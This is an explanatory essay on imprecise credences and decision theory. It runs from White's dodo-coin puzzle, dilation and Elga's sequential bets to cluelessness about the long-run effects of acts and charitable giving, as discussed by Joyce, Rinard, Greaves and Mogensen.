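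Joyce thinks that an unknown chance sometimes calls for a single probability rather than a range. In an example that Mogensen reports, someone picks a coin at random from an urn. Each coin has a black side and a grey side, and for every coin that favours black, the urn holds another that favours grey by the same amount. The chance that the chosen coin lands grey could be almost anything, but because the coins pair off, our credence in grey should be exactly 1/2. Joyce can therefore agree with the principle of indifference when we know that the possibilities are symmetrical, and the dispute is about cases where we don't know this.

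### White's coin puzzle

White designed a puzzle to show that ranges of probability have absurd consequences. Suppose we have no idea whether the dodo could swim, so our credence ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer paints over a fair coin so that we can't tell which side is heads. She then writes the true claim, either "could swim" or "could not swim", on the heads side and the false one on the other. She tosses the coin, and it lands with "could swim" facing up.

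Before the toss, our credence in heads was 1/2. Now we know that the coin landed heads if and only if the dodo could swim, so our credence in heads must equal our credence that the dodo could swim.

We can work out the change for each function in our set. Suppose one of them gives the dodo a 0.9 probability of being able to swim. The label "could swim" faces up if that claim is true and the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, or if it is false and the coin lands tails, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The probability of heads, given this label, is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.

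| Probability that the dodo could swim | Heads, before we look | Heads, if we see "could swim" | Heads, if we see "could not swim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Since our set includes every probability from 0 to 1, our credence in heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole range. This widening is called *dilation*. It happens whichever label we see, so we know in advance that looking at the coin will make us less certain about a fair toss.

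White thinks our credence in heads should stay at 1/2. We don't know which label is true, so seeing one seems to give us no information about how the coin landed or about dodos. If our credence in heads is still 1/2, our credence that the dodo could swim must also be 1/2, and it must have been 1/2 before we saw the label. The puzzle would then support the principle of indifference.

Joyce replies that the label can be evidence about the toss. Seeing "could swim" should make us more confident in heads if we were already fairly confident that the dodo could swim, and less confident if we were fairly confident that it couldn't. The label is irrelevant only if our credence that the dodo could swim is exactly 1/2, which is what White was trying to prove. Someone with no settled view about dodos doesn't know whether the label should raise or lower their confidence in heads, so it is reasonable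 for that credence to widen into a range.

He also denies that we end up with the same beliefs whichever label we see. The range for heads is the same, but the last two columns of the table show that the functions behind it are reversed. Heads goes with being able to swim if we see "could swim", and with being unable to swim if we see "could not swim".

This matters for van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, roughly the rule that our present credence should match the credence we expect to have later. If we know that our credence in heads will soon range from 0 to 1, the rule seems to require that range now. Joyce can answer that we don't expect one particular state of belief, because the two labels lead to different ones. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that combining Joyce's account with the rule still leads to inconsistent beliefs. Supporters of ranges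 would then have to reject the rule or accept precise credences in White's case.

Joyce's reply answers White's argument for 1/2 well, but dilation still causes a practical problem. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. Before we look, our expected gain is 10 cents. Afterwards, it ranges from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60. If we judge every option by its lowest expected value, we will buy the ticket before looking but refuse it afterwards, so we should be willing to pay up to 10 cents not to look.

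### Ranges that never narrow

Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a range from 0 to 1, which seems a natural way to represent having no evidence, conflicts with plausible claims about how confident we should be. Suppose one urn holds only green marbles, and we know nothing about the marbles in another. We should surely be more confident of drawing green from the first urn than from the second. But if our set of probability functions includes some on which the second urn is certain to produce green, not every function in the set supports this comparison.

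Rinard also argues that such a range can prevent us from learning. To update a set of probability functions, we condition each function on the evidence and discard any that assigned the evidence a probability of 0. The range narrows only if the remaining functions come closer together.

Carnap's imaginary cases show when this happens. Using one of his functions is like having already seen some number of tosses of a coin. If our set includes every way of dividing these imaginary tosses between heads and tails that gives both some share, our credence in heads before any real toss can be anything between 0 and 1. The table shows our credence in another head after a run of heads.

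| Most imaginary tosses allowed | Before any toss | After 9 heads in 9 | After 90 heads in 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 | 0.98 to 1 |
| 20 | 0 to 1 | 0.31 to 1 | 0.82 to 1 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With a limit of 20, the slowest function to change has almost 20 imaginary tails, so after 90 real heads it gives heads on the next toss a probability of about 90/110, or 0.82. Without a limit, the set includes a function with so many imaginary tails that 90 heads make almost no difference.

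So a person can start with a full range and still learn, but only by excluding the functions that change least in response to evidence. The example doesn't determine whether the limit on imaginary cases should be 2 or 20. Carnap had to choose a single number of imaginary cases, while someone who uses a set of functions has to choose a maximum. This is a weaker assumption, but it still affects what the person believes after ninety tosses.

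### Choices that a range leaves undecided

If we have one probability function, we can choose the option with the highest expected value. But that option may differ from one function to another if we have several. According to the *maximality rule*, which Mogensen discusses, we may choose any option unless another has a higher expected value on every function in our set.

Elga's best-known objection is that this permits us to turn down a sure gain. Suppose our credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers us two bets, one right after the other, and we know in advance that we will be offered both. The dry bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The wet bet wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. If we accept both, we gain $5 whatever the weather.

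If the probability of rain is 0.1, the dry bet has an expected gain of $12.50 and the wet bet an expected loss of $7.50. If it is 0.8, the dry bet has an expected loss of $5 and the wet bet an expected gain of $10. The maximality rule therefore lets us refuse each bet, and if we refuse both, we miss a certain gain of $5. Someone with a precise credence would never refuse both, because the dry bet is worth taking if the probability of rain is below 0.6 and the wet bet if it is above 0.4, so at least one is always worth taking.

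We could avoid the problem by judging each option by its lowest expected value. If we accept the dry bet, we will accept the wet one too, because together they give us a sure $5. If we refuse the dry bet, we will also refuse the wet one, because on its own it could have an expected loss of $7.50. Knowing this, we accept both. But Mogensen thinks this rule is too pessimistic, since it always requires us to act as if the worst estimate were correct.

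Another answer is that a series of choices can be irrational even if each choice in it is permissible. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) goes further and argues that our complicated intuitions about choices made over time support imprecise credences. This defence is reasonable if we can plan ahead, but less helpful when we can't foresee the later choice, or when a single decision is so uncertain that almost anything is permissible.

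### The remote effects of small acts

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that this kind of uncertainty affects nearly everything we do. If we judge acts by their consequences, we should count all the consequences, including those in the distant future, but we can't foresee most of them. Mogensen gives the example of Johann Kühberger, who reportedly saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

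Small acts can have large effects too. Suppose a man stops to help an old lady across the road. Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* that this slightly delays both of them and, through them, other people. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child does is then partly a consequence of the man's stopping to help.

The good and bad effects probably won't cancel out. Suppose helping the old lady has a value of 1 and leads to 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1. Their total will typically be about 80 in either direction, and the probability that helping turns out better overall is only 50.4 per cent. The typical total grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. We therefore have almost no idea which act will turn out better, a predicament Lenman calls *cluelessness*.

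### Simple cluelessness

Greaves replies that we can still choose by expected value. Each later effect is as likely to add 1 as to subtract 1, so its expected value is 0. The expected value of helping is still 1, even though the actual result will almost certainly be very different.

This requires us to give equal probability to effects we know nothing about. Suppose helping the old lady is worth 1 unit of value, and a future dictator would cause a billion units of harm. We have a credence of one in a million that helping her would lead to his birth and refusing would not, and the same credence that refusing would lead to it and helping would not. These possibilities contribute −1,000 and +1,000 to the expected value of helping, so they cancel and leave the original 1. But if one credence were 1 per cent higher than the other, the difference would be 10, which is more than the help was worth,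 so the two credences have to match almost exactly for the unknown effects not to matter.

Lenman doesn't accept that these probabilities must be equal, because he rejects the principle of indifference. Greaves argues that examples like the unknown colour of a book refute only an unrestricted version of the principle. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing does, and it would be arbitrary to believe one more than the other. She calls cases like this *simple cluelessness*.

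Her restriction deals well with the problem of choosing a list. Each story has exactly one counterpart, which we get by swapping "help" and "refuse" throughout. Dividing a story into ten more detailed ones also divides its counterpart into ten, so the stories still cancel.

Greaves also claims that we rely on indifference when we follow a doctor's advice, because medical statistics start from flat priors. This is less convincing, since a doctor can often base the prior for a disease on how common it is.

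We still need this symmetry if we use a set of probability functions. If some functions in the set made one credence about the dictator 1 per cent higher, and others made the other credence 1 per cent higher, the expected value of helping would range from −9 to 11, and we would be clueless again. To avoid this, every function in the set must treat a story and its counterpart alike, as it would the paired coins in Joyce's urn.

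*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails. Real acts are less symmetrical than the dictator stories suggest. Someone who sees the man helping might be inspired to help others, and the old lady might live longer than if she had crossed alone. We have some reason to expect these effects from helping rather than from refusing, so they have no exact counterparts. The argument from symmetry works only for the effects that remain after we account for such reasons.

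### Complex cluelessness

In *complex cluelessness*, we have some reasons to expect one act to have better unforeseen effects than another, and other reasons to expect the opposite, but we don't know how to weigh them. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides insecticide-treated bednets. Mogensen compares this charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500.

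Preventing a child's death also affects the size of the population. The child may grow up to have children, but parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. Mogensen notes that some studies find that lower birth rates fully offset the lives saved, while others find only a partial offset. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. More people might produce more inventions, but they might also strain the environment more.

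Suppose a donor has $9,000, enough to save about two children with bednets. To keep the numbers simple, we count each life as 1 and a wish as 0, and suppose that the indirect effects of the bednets would be worth either +50 or −50. If p is the probability that they are good, the expected value of the bednets is

2 + 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 48.

If the donor divides her credence equally between good and bad effects, p is 0.5 and the bednets have an expected value of 2. But she could instead divide it equally among five possible mechanisms, two beneficial (inventions and economic growth) and three harmful (environmental damage, strain on public services and weaker local government). Then p is 0.4 and the bednets have an expected value of −8, so she should pay for wishes instead.

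Greaves thinks the principle of indifference doesn't apply to the question of population size, because the arguments for a larger population aren't symmetrical with the arguments against it, and no plausible principle requires a credence of 1/2 whenever arguments are inconclusive.

If the donor uses a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of the bednets ranges from −18 to 22, and the maximality rule permits her to choose either charity. If bednets were half the price, she could save four children, but the expected value would still range from −16 to 24, which wouldn't help her decide. But in the case of the old lady, even a small benefit decides the matter, because the unknown effects cancel exactly.

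Greaves thinks the maximality rule may not give the best account of such undecided choices. The rule permits both charities, so the donor could simply pick one, as we would pick between two identical bales of hay, but people often find these choices far more troubling than that. She suggests it may instead be *indeterminate* whether each choice is permissible, because the probability functions in the donor's set disagree about it.

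She also takes seriously the view that the donor should settle on one probability and act on it. We decide about jobs, children and even caffeine without being able to weigh the reasons on both sides precisely, and most of us don't find this paralysing. That is a good reason not to treat cluelessness as a special problem for charity, although it doesn't show that our everyday choices are justified.

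### How wide the range has to be

Mogensen argues that someone who wants to do the most good, and who uses ranges of probability and the maximality rule, need not prefer funding bednets to granting wishes. The distant future could contain so many people that tiny changes in the risk of human extinction would matter more than the children the donor saves. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, a donation that raised the risk by more than two parts in ten million billion would do more harm than saving two children does good, and nobody can measure effects that small.

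The conclusion can change if the donor considers more options. Suppose she could also support family planning, which has an expected value of 50 − 100p because it reduces the population.

| Probability that a larger population is good | Bednets | Wishes | Family planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −18 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 22 | 0 | −20 |

p is the probability that a larger population is good, and we assume that bednets increase the population. Wishes are never the best option, because bednets are better whenever p is above 0.48 and family planning is better whenever p is below 0.5. But neither is better than wishes on every probability function, so the maximality rule still permits wishes. Mogensen also considers a stricter rule that would exclude wishes, because it permits an option only if it is best on at least one function. He doubts that we can be sure a family planning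 programme with such reliable benefits exists.

The choice also depends on the endpoints of the range. If it runs from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.3 to 0.7, bednets have a higher expected value than wishes on every probability function. Mogensen accepts that he can't prove our credences must be spread widely enough to leave the choice open, and relies on the intuition that they should be. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of charity evaluators are correct, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

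*Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* (Buhler 2025) objects that Mogensen understates our uncertainty by leaving out important things we may be clueless about. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a rational person can refuse to settle on a precise credence. If so, we might have no reason to consider most attempts to improve the far future good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation. The post adds that accepting indeterminate beliefs doesn't by itself imply large changes in which causes to support.

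Someone who prefers precise credences could reply that the donor is merely unsure which probability is right, and should average over the possibilities. If p is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 0.7, its average is 0.5, and the bednets have an expected value of 2. But the donor could describe the same range by the odds of bad effects against good ones, which lie between 3/7 and 7/3. If those odds are uniformly distributed, the average of p is about 0.445, and the expected value of the bednets is about −3.5. Whether bednets have a higher expected value than wishes therefore depends on which quantity she treats as uniform, just as the answer about the wine and water depended on which ratio we used.
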